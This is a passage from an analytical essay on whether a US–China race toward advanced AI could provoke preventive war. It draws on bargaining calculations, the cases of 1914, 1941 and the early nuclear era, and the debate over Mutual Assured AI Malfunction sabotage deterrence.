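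In late 2026 only the last of the six conditions clearly holds. The American lead, measured in months, is probably shorter than it was in 2023. A nuclear power that looks after its forces will probably keep its deterrent. An attack on data centres in the United States would be an attack on the home territory of a nuclear power. All of this suggests that war is unlikely. If the six conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be less than 2 per cent.

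These conditions are not independent, however. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion in American data centres would make the shift in power look large and fast, and the loss look permanent. The trailing power would also learn which buildings mattered. The probability of an attack could therefore rise sharply within a few weeks, even if it is low on average, and Burdette and Demelash's reassuring finding is a poor guide to that situation.

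The leader can change the cost and effectiveness of a strike more easily than it can change its rival's beliefs. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating AI data centres so that development does not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. In the example, if a strike's chance of working fell from 60 to 30 per cent, a retaliation cost of 0.5 would be enough to deter it, instead of 2.

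### Why the leader might attack first

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies concerns an attack by the leader, which has a monopoly on AGI, whereas the usual worry is an attack by the trailing power. The leader would attack to stop its rival from catching up, and this would still be a preventive attack because the leader expects its advantage to shrink.

The same inequality applies to any power whose chances are about to fall, if the rising power will set the terms next year. By this calculation, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, a trailing power with a 0.4 chance of winning attacks only if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 0.094 within a year. A leader with a 0.9 chance attacks if it expects a fall of only 0.04, because a likely winner has more to gain from fighting today. A monopolist would also know from its own systems what AGI could do, while a power without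 AGI would be guessing. Neither figure includes the harm of nuclear retaliation, which would restrain both powers.

American analysts have begun to openly discuss intervening against China's AI programme. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might act to keep China from building AGI. An entry in the OECD's incident database is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), but the think tank's own summary proposes only the exercise. Although discussing an option is a long way from adopting it, Chinese planners have to take the possibility of a strike seriously. If they came to expect one soon, they would have a motive for a pre-emptive attack as well as a preventive one.

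CNAS divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one alone has it, and both have it. The trailing power has its strongest motive to attack while its rival is on the verge of AGI. A state that alone has AGI has its strongest motive when its rival is about to catch up. CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. A government could then miss the moment when it meant to act, or wrongly think it had come.

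### Is a slow, unclear race more dangerous?

That possibility is the basis of Kreps's argument in the RAND collection that the danger lies in the run-up to AGI, not its arrival. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. One state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, and each ends up assuming the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities, and the result was a series of crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

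Kreps thinks AI makes this worse, because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot inspect. Governments also do not control companies' timetables, so a commercial decision could look hostile. She proposes a faster and more open race, and hopes that AGI could then help governments foresee how a rival would react to a move.

Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how well a rival's models perform and how much compute went into them. She concedes that a state that discloses this information may lose out to one that does not, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Without disclosure, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty, but each side would still have to guess at the other's capabilities while the stakes rose.

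Even with full disclosure, a fast shift in power can lead to war, a danger that the security dilemma leaves out. Better information prevents a war that would start from a mistake, but a trailing power that correctly expects to lose its ability to resist has made no mistake. In the example, a decline from 0.4 to nothing can pass peacefully over five years but not over one. Kreps assumed 15 to 30 years before full AGI. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and argued that the pace itself would make international crises likely. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period is already short, and the greater danger is that power shifts too fast for anyone to bargain over it.

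RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure to act early, but might also discourage governments from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size and date. Both can happen in the example. Suppose the trailing power thinks that either nothing will change next year or it will lose all ability to resist. If the leader gives it the whole of this year's benefit, it attacks only if it puts the chance of losing that ability above about 24 per cent. A government that starts at 10 per cent would therefore wait, while one that starts at 40 per cent would attack.

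Disclosure makes such estimates more accurate, which may raise or lower them. Delaney thinks more shared knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war, but accepts that a country might become more worried after learning more about a rival's AI. Clark sees the same difficulty in briefing politicians about AI. If the danger of attack is highest among leaders who expect AGI to transform the balance of power, then persuading politicians of its importance could make an attack more likely. Clark calls this a trap and does not think the case for informing politicians is airtight, though most people would choose to inform them without hesitation. But governments kept ignorant may learn what is happening all at once and have little time to respond.

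### What does Beijing expect?

The danger that China, as the trailing power, would attack depends on whether its leaders expect AI to overturn the balance of power. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that China would become a serious competitor "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". Public evidence suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has partly done so.

In 2026 CNAS examined whether China was pursuing AGI and found mixed evidence. Beijing is giving AGI a higher priority among its AI goals, but AGI does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to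 superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea of a race with China grew out of American debates. Researchers and officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to focus on China as the state that might misuse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for an American race assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. If Chinese leaders have no plans to race, the United States could slow down without much fear of being overtaken, and Beijing would have little reason to attack, since it would not think AGI worth fighting over.

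There is evidence on the other side. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy, and the chief executive of Alibaba speaks of superintelligence as the goal. But a company raising money and recruiting researchers has its own reasons to talk this way, and its ambitions are weak evidence of what the Politburo fears. CNAS notes that Chinese and American leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. This shows that AI has the attention of China's top leaders, but not that any of them expects the country to lose its independence over it.

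Beijing's actions are better evidence of what it expects than its statements are. Wang reports that the Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips and restricts their purchases of American ones. A government that expected permanent subjugation within a few years would be unlikely to make it harder for its best labs to get the best chips. It might be misjudging how soon Chinese chips will catch up, but it would still believe that it has time. This isn't proof, because a state secretly preparing an attack would also try to look calm.

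The calm may last even if AI becomes much stronger. One of Delaney's readers expected other governments to see even very advanced AI as a harmless commercial product, with military uses appearing so gradually that its arrival would be more like the spread of computers than the invention of nuclear weapons. If that is right, Beijing might recognise the shift only after its chance of winning a war had fallen too low for an attack to make sense. A sudden, public breakthrough that alarmed China somewhat earlier would be more dangerous, because China would still have the means to act and would think it had little time left.

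If fear of American AI does contribute to a war, it may do so by worsening the existing dispute over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there leads to war. A war there could cut the supply of chips that sustains the American lead, and Beijing already claims Taiwan for other reasons. A Chinese government that would never bomb American data centres to prevent superintelligence might still be less willing to back down over Taiwan because it expected to be weaker in the next crisis.

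## What did earlier powers do when time was running against them?

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Germany's generals were sure that Germany would be weaker in the next crisis. Germany and Austria-Hungary faced an alliance of France and Russia. The German plan was to invade France first, through Belgium, and deal with Russia afterwards, which could work only if Russia was slow to bring its army to the border. In 1913 Russia agreed with France on a railway programme that by 1917 or 1918 would move Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster (Stevenson 2016, *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*). According to 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, Russia's "Great Programme" of 1914 would also enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. Russia would then have 8,358 rapid-firing field guns, while Germany had 6,004.

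*Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* recounts how Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, used these forecasts to argue for war. In May Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances. A few weeks later he told the German foreign minister that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war.

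Germany was rich enough to arm faster instead of going to war. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites Ferguson's estimate that it was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence. But the government was in deficit, and had needed Socialist votes for a one-off wealth tax to pay for the army law of 1913. By May 1914 Moltke could expect nothing more from parliament. When a Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian heir in June, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and within six weeks all the main European powers except Italy were at war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". The generals had told him that Germany could still fight a war without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

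Historians still disagree about what Berlin intended. Fritz Fischer, whose books shaped the debate in the 1960s, held that the government decided in early July to use the assassination to start a continental war. Most historians now think that Berlin at first hoped Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia alone. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that the chancellor was thinking of preventive war at all, despite his later admission. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it might be the last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong.

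Stephen Schuker objects to calling the First World War preventive, since German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. But a government can fear what its rival will be able to do without evidence of what the rival plans. Robert Jervis thinks German fears about a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable, though better policies might have dealt with them.

France and Russia fit the theory less well. Their position was improving every year, so they should have wanted to wait. Yet General Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote at the height of the crisis that, strategically, France would never find a better occasion, although he privately thought that another year of preparation would have helped. A few days after the war began, President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation.

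Marc Trachtenberg takes this as evidence that preventive thinking was not peculiar to Germany. Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised only because they correctly believed Germany was set on war. Both countries also had their own reasons to hurry. France could count on Russian help in a dispute over the Balkans, but perhaps not in a dispute over something else. Stevenson adds that Poincaré may have feared that the newly elected National Assembly would weaken the law that had lengthened military service.

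Stevenson sees the arms race as a necessary but not sufficient cause of the outbreak of war. Both sides thought Germany and Austria-Hungary were in decline. This made the German army eager to act quickly and made France and Russia readier to risk war than to back down, as France had done in 1905 and Russia in 1909. So a power whose position is improving may become less willing to compromise in a crisis, even though it would gain by waiting.

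Germany's generals, too, could favour war without expecting an easy victory. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and on the night of 30 July 1914 he wept as he told an aide that a world war was coming. Even so, he thought Germany's chances would be worse later.

### Japan in 1941

Japan was already behind the United States in naval tonnage and expected to fall much further behind. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that the Japanese navy forecast its tonnage at 70 per cent of the American total in late 1941, 65 in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944. A Japanese account, *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, gives nearly the same figures and adds that 50 per cent was the most optimistic view of 1943. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons under construction or planned,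 and Japan had less than 320,000. The gap in aircraft was even wider. The Japanese navy expected to build 12,000 planes in 1944, while the United States would build more than 100,000.

The 70 per cent figure includes American ships in the Atlantic. In the Pacific, Japan had more of some types of warship when it attacked, including ten aircraft carriers to America's three. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could "run wild" for six months or a year, but that he had no confidence in a war of two or three years.

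Japan's oil supply gave it an even shorter deadline. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, which cut off about 80 per cent of its oil. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, reports that Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. The head of the government's Planning Board expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years. Roosevelt had predicted in 1940 that cutting off the oil would push Japan to attack the oil-producing Dutch East Indies. According to Record, Roosevelt learned only after returning from a conference with Churchill in August that all oil exports had stopped, and for reasons that remain unclear he let the ban stand.

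Japan's leaders disagreed about what to do. Nagano initially advised dropping the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, asked to meet Roosevelt, but Washington wanted the main disputes settled first, and Konoye resigned in October. Washington would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Record points out that Tokyo also had no assurance that Washington would not then demand Manchuria and Korea. This was the kind of commitment problem Fearon described, because a Japan that had given up its conquests and still depended on American oil could hardly have resisted the next demand.

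On 1 November 1941 the navy minister told his colleagues that Japan had a very good chance in the early stages of a war, but that he had little confidence in one that went into a third year. He also warned that if talks dragged on and then failed, Japan would have to fight at a great disadvantage. Four days later the army's chief of staff argued that Japan's position worsened with every day of delay. British forces in Malaya, for example, were already eight times as large as before the war in Europe. The government gave its diplomats until midnight on 30 November, decided on war the next day, and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

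The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called Japan's decision to go to war with the United States "a strategic imbecility". *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War* describes war with the United States and Britain as preposterous given Japan's national power, and says this made it hard for officials to put a reasonable plan before the emperor. Record disagrees that the decision was simply irrational. Japan's leaders knew they could not conquer the United States, but they hoped to seize and fortify the western Pacific and make the war so painful that the American public would accept a settlement. Record thinks they underestimated American resolve, but that pride and the threat of economic ruin made war seem better to them than submission.

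The bargaining example from earlier sections helps to explain why a power as weak as Japan attacked. There, a trailing power with only a one in ten chance of winning prefers to wait, because fighting is worth 0.8 to it and one more year's full benefit is worth 1. The embargo meant that Japan could not expect a good year if it waited. Suppose the trailing power's chance is about to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. If the leader gives it all of this year's benefit, waiting is worth 1.36 and the trailing power keeps the peace. If the leader gives it nothing, waiting is worth 0.36 and it attacks. A leader that wants to wait can therefore start the war it is trying to avoid by withholding benefits from its rival in the meantime.

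Japan's forecast proved too optimistic. Record reports that the United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war and Japan built 589.

### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was a leader whose advantage was about to shrink. It alone had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was widely expected to build one eventually. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought 1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month.

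Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union became widespread in American planning after 1945 and influenced war plans. But its supporters were often cryptic, because it conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so historians have trouble judging how much support it had. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech openly favouring a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned it.

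Moral reluctance was one obstacle, and another was that American planners doubted an atomic attack would win a war. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee in 1948 to study the question. It reported in May 1949, three months before the American atomic monopoly ended, that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs approved a war plan that made the same assumption. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, reached a similar judgement and warned that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

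The American government could also try to stay ahead by building up its own arms. President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and military spending rose steeply after the Korean War began that June. German generals in 1914 had wanted a similar buildup but could not get the money.

In the earlier calculation, a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning would attack to prevent a fall of only 0.04 in that chance. The Joint Chiefs were not that confident. If they thought they had an even chance of winning and that war would destroy half of what they were fighting over, an attack would make sense only if they expected their chance to fall by more than about 0.17 within a year. RAND's finding that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one may still be right, but in the clearest historical case the monopolist did not attack.

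### China's nuclear programme

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and expected China to test its first within a few years. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams to destroy them. American officials also discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues most on the president's mind.

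Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, interpret this as an attempt to discuss joint action, by military means if necessary. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, thinks Kennedy had no specific plan and was not pressing for a strike. The Soviet government did not take up the idea.

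Many American officials concluded that the loss was tolerable. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which found that a Chinese bomb need not restrict American responses to aggression in Asia. The study also found that even long-range Chinese missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries, so American policy did not need to change. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received it favourably. The article's title probably claims too much for one document, since Kennedy's advisers had considered military action without carrying it out before the study could influence anyone. But the study's reasoning fits what Washington did: it let China test a bomb in October 1964 and continued to rely on deterrence. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's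 direct military value to China as deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

The Soviet Union faced the same question in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. No attack followed, and Beijing agreed to border talks in October. Moscow may have been threatening an attack to get those talks.

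### Why some fought and others did not

All of these governments expected to lose ground, but they differed in what they could do about it short of war.

| Case | Strength at the time | What it expected | Other ways to respond | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Roughly a match for its enemies | Much stronger Russian and French armies by about 1917 | More arms, which parliament would not fund | Accepted war |
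| Japan, 1941 | Behind overall, ahead in Pacific carriers | 30 per cent of American naval tonnage by 1944, and no oil | Give up China and Indochina | Attacked |
| United States, 1945–50 | Only nuclear power until 1949 | A Soviet bomb, probably about 1953 | Build more and stronger bombs | Did not attack |
| United States, early 1960s | Far ahead of China | A Chinese bomb within a few years | Continue with deterrence | Did not attack |

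Germany and Japan went to war when they thought they had no acceptable alternative, whereas the United States had one on both occasions. This pattern comes from four famous cases, and there are probably exceptions. After 1871, for instance, the new German Empire stayed at peace with its neighbours for more than forty years, although its generals sometimes wanted a preventive war.

### Wars that did not happen

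A list of wars is a misleading guide to how states respond to decline because it leaves out the occasions when no war followed. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* records that Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, asked Chancellor Otto von Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, demanded one in 1905. The political leaders refused all three times, and Schlieffen's demand probably led to his dismissal.

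If 1914 is the fourth occasion, the generals pushed for war four times and got it once. Someone who studied only 1914 would conclude that a declining Germany always fought. Even one in four probably exaggerates the risk, because the count leaves out years in which Germany's outlook was getting worse and nobody proposed a war.

Stevenson also compares arms races that ended differently. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the elder Moltke thought it better to fight at once than to let France enlarge and modernise its army, and French commanders also thought the moment was favourable. Between 1887 and 1893 the continental powers armed quickly during a period of diplomatic tension, but that race ended in a fairly stable balance with larger armies. *The New History of World War I* notes that theories of the security dilemma drew largely on the single case of 1914. Gavin (2019) writes in *Nuclear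 Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that political scientists and officials want general lessons from the past, whereas good historians emphasise uncertainty and context.

Quantitative studies reduce this bias by also counting attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could identify from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found attacks more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious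 consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

Attacks on nuclear programs have been relatively rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen since 1941, though governments have seriously considered others. Some attacks took place during existing wars, while others came in peacetime, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

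FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat published research, records that another team reran the statistical analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not show that the original list of cases was complete. Plans for attacks that never happened usually stay secret for decades, and some governments never open their archives.

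The finding about retaliation is of limited use for the United States and China, because none of the targets in the 2010 study had nuclear weapons. Unless a target had a nuclear-armed ally, an attacker could expect conventional retaliation at worst. The study shows that such retaliation often fails to deter, but not that states would ignore the risk of losing their own cities.

### From battleships to AI

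These cases most resemble the AI race in the decisions that governments faced. Before Germany and Japan went to war, their leaders compared their chances in an immediate war with their chances two or three years later, and asked whether they could accept the peace that waiting would bring. Chinese leaders could make the same comparison. The United States decided in the 1960s that it could accept a Chinese bomb, and China may decide that it can accept an American lead in AI, particularly if the lead does not threaten its nuclear deterrent.

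Forecasts of AI are much less certain than forecasts of fleets. A large warship takes years to build, so most of the American fleet of 1944 was already on order in 1941. No comparable list of orders exists for the AI systems of 2029. Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent, and Chinese planners can see that the United States is pulling further ahead in both. They cannot calculate how large a lead in AI this will produce, since an estimated sixteenfold American advantage in compute has produced a lead of only about seven months.

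Even forecasts based on solid figures can go wrong. American intelligence was wrong by about four years on when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Russia was due to complete its great army programme in 1917, but the state collapsed in revolution that year. The war did much to cause that collapse, so nobody knows how strong Russia would have been in peacetime. A Chinese government that remembered such mistakes would have good reason to hesitate before starting a war over a forecast of AI progress.

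Copying also makes AI different from most of these cases. A trailing AI power can stay close by training its models on the leader's outputs or stealing the models themselves, which is easier than fighting. Japan could not catch up by copying American shipyards, and Yamamoto warned that anyone who had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields knew that Japan could not win a naval race. The best precedent for AI is the atomic bomb. Spies gave Moscow the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Copying also makes the leader's advantage less secure, which could tempt it to strike first. The United States resisted that temptation after 1945, although it had no nuclear reply to fear until 1949.

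Chips are much harder to copy, so they are the part of the AI competition that most resembles oil in 1941. One of Record's lessons from Japan is that economic sanctions can amount to an act of war. American chip controls are much milder than the oil embargo, because Chinese companies can still get some American chips, and China's ships and factories run without them. If AI came to matter as much to China's economy and army as oil did to Japan's, an equally complete cut-off of chips would put Beijing under much the same pressure as Tokyo faced in 1941.

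Nuclear weapons are the most important difference between these cases and the present. Neither Germany nor Japan faced an enemy that could destroy its cities within an hour. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb in 1949, and China before it got the bomb in October 1964, although China was still formally allied with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Only the Soviet Union, in 1969, considered attacking another nuclear power, and it held back even though China's arsenal was tiny. That case is the closest to the present, but it is only one case, and Moscow may never have meant to attack.

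Prasad and Welch worry more about a China that catches up for a while and then expects to fall back than about one that stays behind. In that position, Xi Jinping might think his chance to act over Taiwan was passing, so they want the United States to widen its lead. The wars of 1870 and 1914 give this worry some support, because in each a power that still felt able to fight expected to be weaker soon. But Chinese labs have come close to the American frontier twice since the start of 2025 and then fallen back, and there is no public sign that Beijing saw either moment as a time to act.

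## What can the trailing power do short of war?

Germany and Japan went to war partly because their leaders thought every alternative was worse. A power that trails in AI has more alternatives. It can copy the leader's models, race with less care, sabotage the leader's projects, restrict the chip supply that runs through Taiwan, or ask for a mutual pause. All of these reduce what the leader can expect to gain by waiting.

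In the worked example, the leader gets 6.8 by settling now and 7.34 by waiting a year, if it receives half the benefit in the meantime and the trailing power's chance of winning a war falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The disputed benefit is worth 10 in all, so the leader's extra 0.54 comes out of the trailing power's share, which drops from 3.2 to 2.66. A war would also be worth 3.2 to the trailing power, so in this example any gain the leader makes by waiting leaves its rival with less than the rival would expect from fighting. Nuclear weapons may rule out a war, but the rival still has a strong reason to look for a way short of war to stop the loss.

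The table shows how five such responses could change the leader's sum. The effects are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| Trailing power's response | Assumed effect during the year | Value of waiting to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its chance of winning falls to 0.3 | 7.34 |
| Copies the leader's models | Its chance falls only to 0.35 | 6.98 |
| Disrupts the chip supply | Its chance falls only to 0.35, and the leader receives 0.3 this year instead of 0.5 | 6.78 |
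| Sabotages the leader's AI work | An 80 per cent chance that its position does not worsen | 6.76 |
| Obtains a mutual pause | Its chance stays at 0.4 | 6.62 |
| Races with less care | Its chance falls to 0.3, with a 10 per cent risk that both lose everything | 6.61 |

Settling now is still worth 6.80. Waiting is therefore still better if the trailing power only copies, but not if it succeeds with any of the other four responses.

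### Copying and haste

Chinese labs already copy American models on a large scale. This probably helps keep the peace, because a power that expects to stay close behind has less reason to attack, as Delaney argued about theft. In the example, copying that limits the fall to 0.35 raises the trailing power's value of waiting from 2.66 to 3.02, which is much closer to what it could get by fighting.

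A more dangerous option for the trailing power is to race with less care. RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled the race to AGI as a choice of whether to accelerate. They found that if both countries think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both will put speed ahead of safety, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

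A trailing power may gain little by dropping its safety work. In the earlier model of a follower that learns from the leader, the follower ends up 3.4 months behind. If dropping all its safety work raised its own rate of progress by a tenth, the lag would shrink only to 2.6 months. But the leader would share the danger. In the example, the leader should settle now if its rival's haste adds more than about a 7 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose everything, provided that the settlement ends the haste. This resembles the nuclear auction that Fearon described.

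### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest account of sabotage as a strategy. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a situation where any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

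In their argument, a state watches a rival get close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome gives the watching state a reason to act, so it does not need to know how safe the rival's project is.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider sabotage clearly justified against a huge fleet of AI systems doing this. They agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to shape a rival's expectations.

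They think sabotage would be feasible because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs also have weak security, and other states could interrupt the supply of the best chips. A leader that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind in the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because sabotage can escalate gradually, starting with covert interference and becoming more open and severe. A government would see its rival's growing alarm and have time to negotiate. They want states to tie their threats to particular activities, discuss where the limits lie, and avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival would see as drastic escalation. Governments that could sabotage each other's projects would also have a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja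 hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

Under MAIM, a leader would lose most of the gains from waiting. A patient leader expects its largest gains late in the race, when its AI begins to improve itself and its lead compounds, and rivals would intervene then. The leader could stay seven months ahead but could not turn that lead into a decisive advantage. In the example, the trailing power's chance of winning would stop falling, so the leader would get no better terms next year than today.

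But sabotage has to be very reliable if it is to deter by denial alone. If uninterrupted progress would leave the trailing power with no chance of winning next year, waiting is worth 9.5 to the leader. If sabotage would deprive the leader only of this improvement, the leader should go ahead unless sabotage is more than 94 per cent likely to work. The threat can deter even if sabotage is less likely to work, provided it also brings a danger of war. If a nuclear war would do the leader as much harm as losing the whole prize, on top of the damage to the prize itself, the leader should settle once the risk of war exceeds about 18 per cent. Much of MAIM's deterrent effect would therefore come from the danger of escalation, which its gradual steps are supposed to reduce.

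### The critics and the replies

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is the best-known critique. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later restated the objections and proposed an alternative.

Mazarr does not find the threat believable because, he argues, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they need little encouragement to sabotage AI projects. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they grasp the stakes, and note that mutual destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Mazarr's objection is strong against a plan to shut down a whole country's AI industry, but weaker against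 a plan to interrupt one project at a few sites, as long as attackers can tell which sites matter.

Critics also doubt that there is a clear point at which to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. Delaney adds that a leader could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a general framework in which deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. It finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts AI progress with a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else.

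Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a blackout, but AI systems could take over a lab's research with no outward sign.

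Poor intelligence makes the problem worse. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would frighten rivals with or without MAIM. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

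The hardest objection to MAIM is that a state may race on regardless. Rehman and colleagues point out that stopping an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still be useful, because it would push the racing state towards less risky methods and make it spend heavily on protection. They add that rivals would learn the state's intentions if it ignored every warning. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a determined leader, and the 94 per cent figure may explain why one would go on.

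Hendrycks and Khoja's replies also conflict on whether the leader must know who sabotaged its project. They say deterrence does not require identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. But they also regard early sabotage as a message to the leader that it has crossed a line, and a leader that does not know who damaged its project cannot know who objected, or to what.

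Mazarr would rather make sabotage fail by dispersing and hardening AI sites, as Burdette and Demelash also suggest. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want nearly the opposite. They would put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. Hardening would restore the leader's gain from waiting, but it would also give the trailing power a reason to act before the hardening was finished.

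### Three claims that decide whether sabotage works

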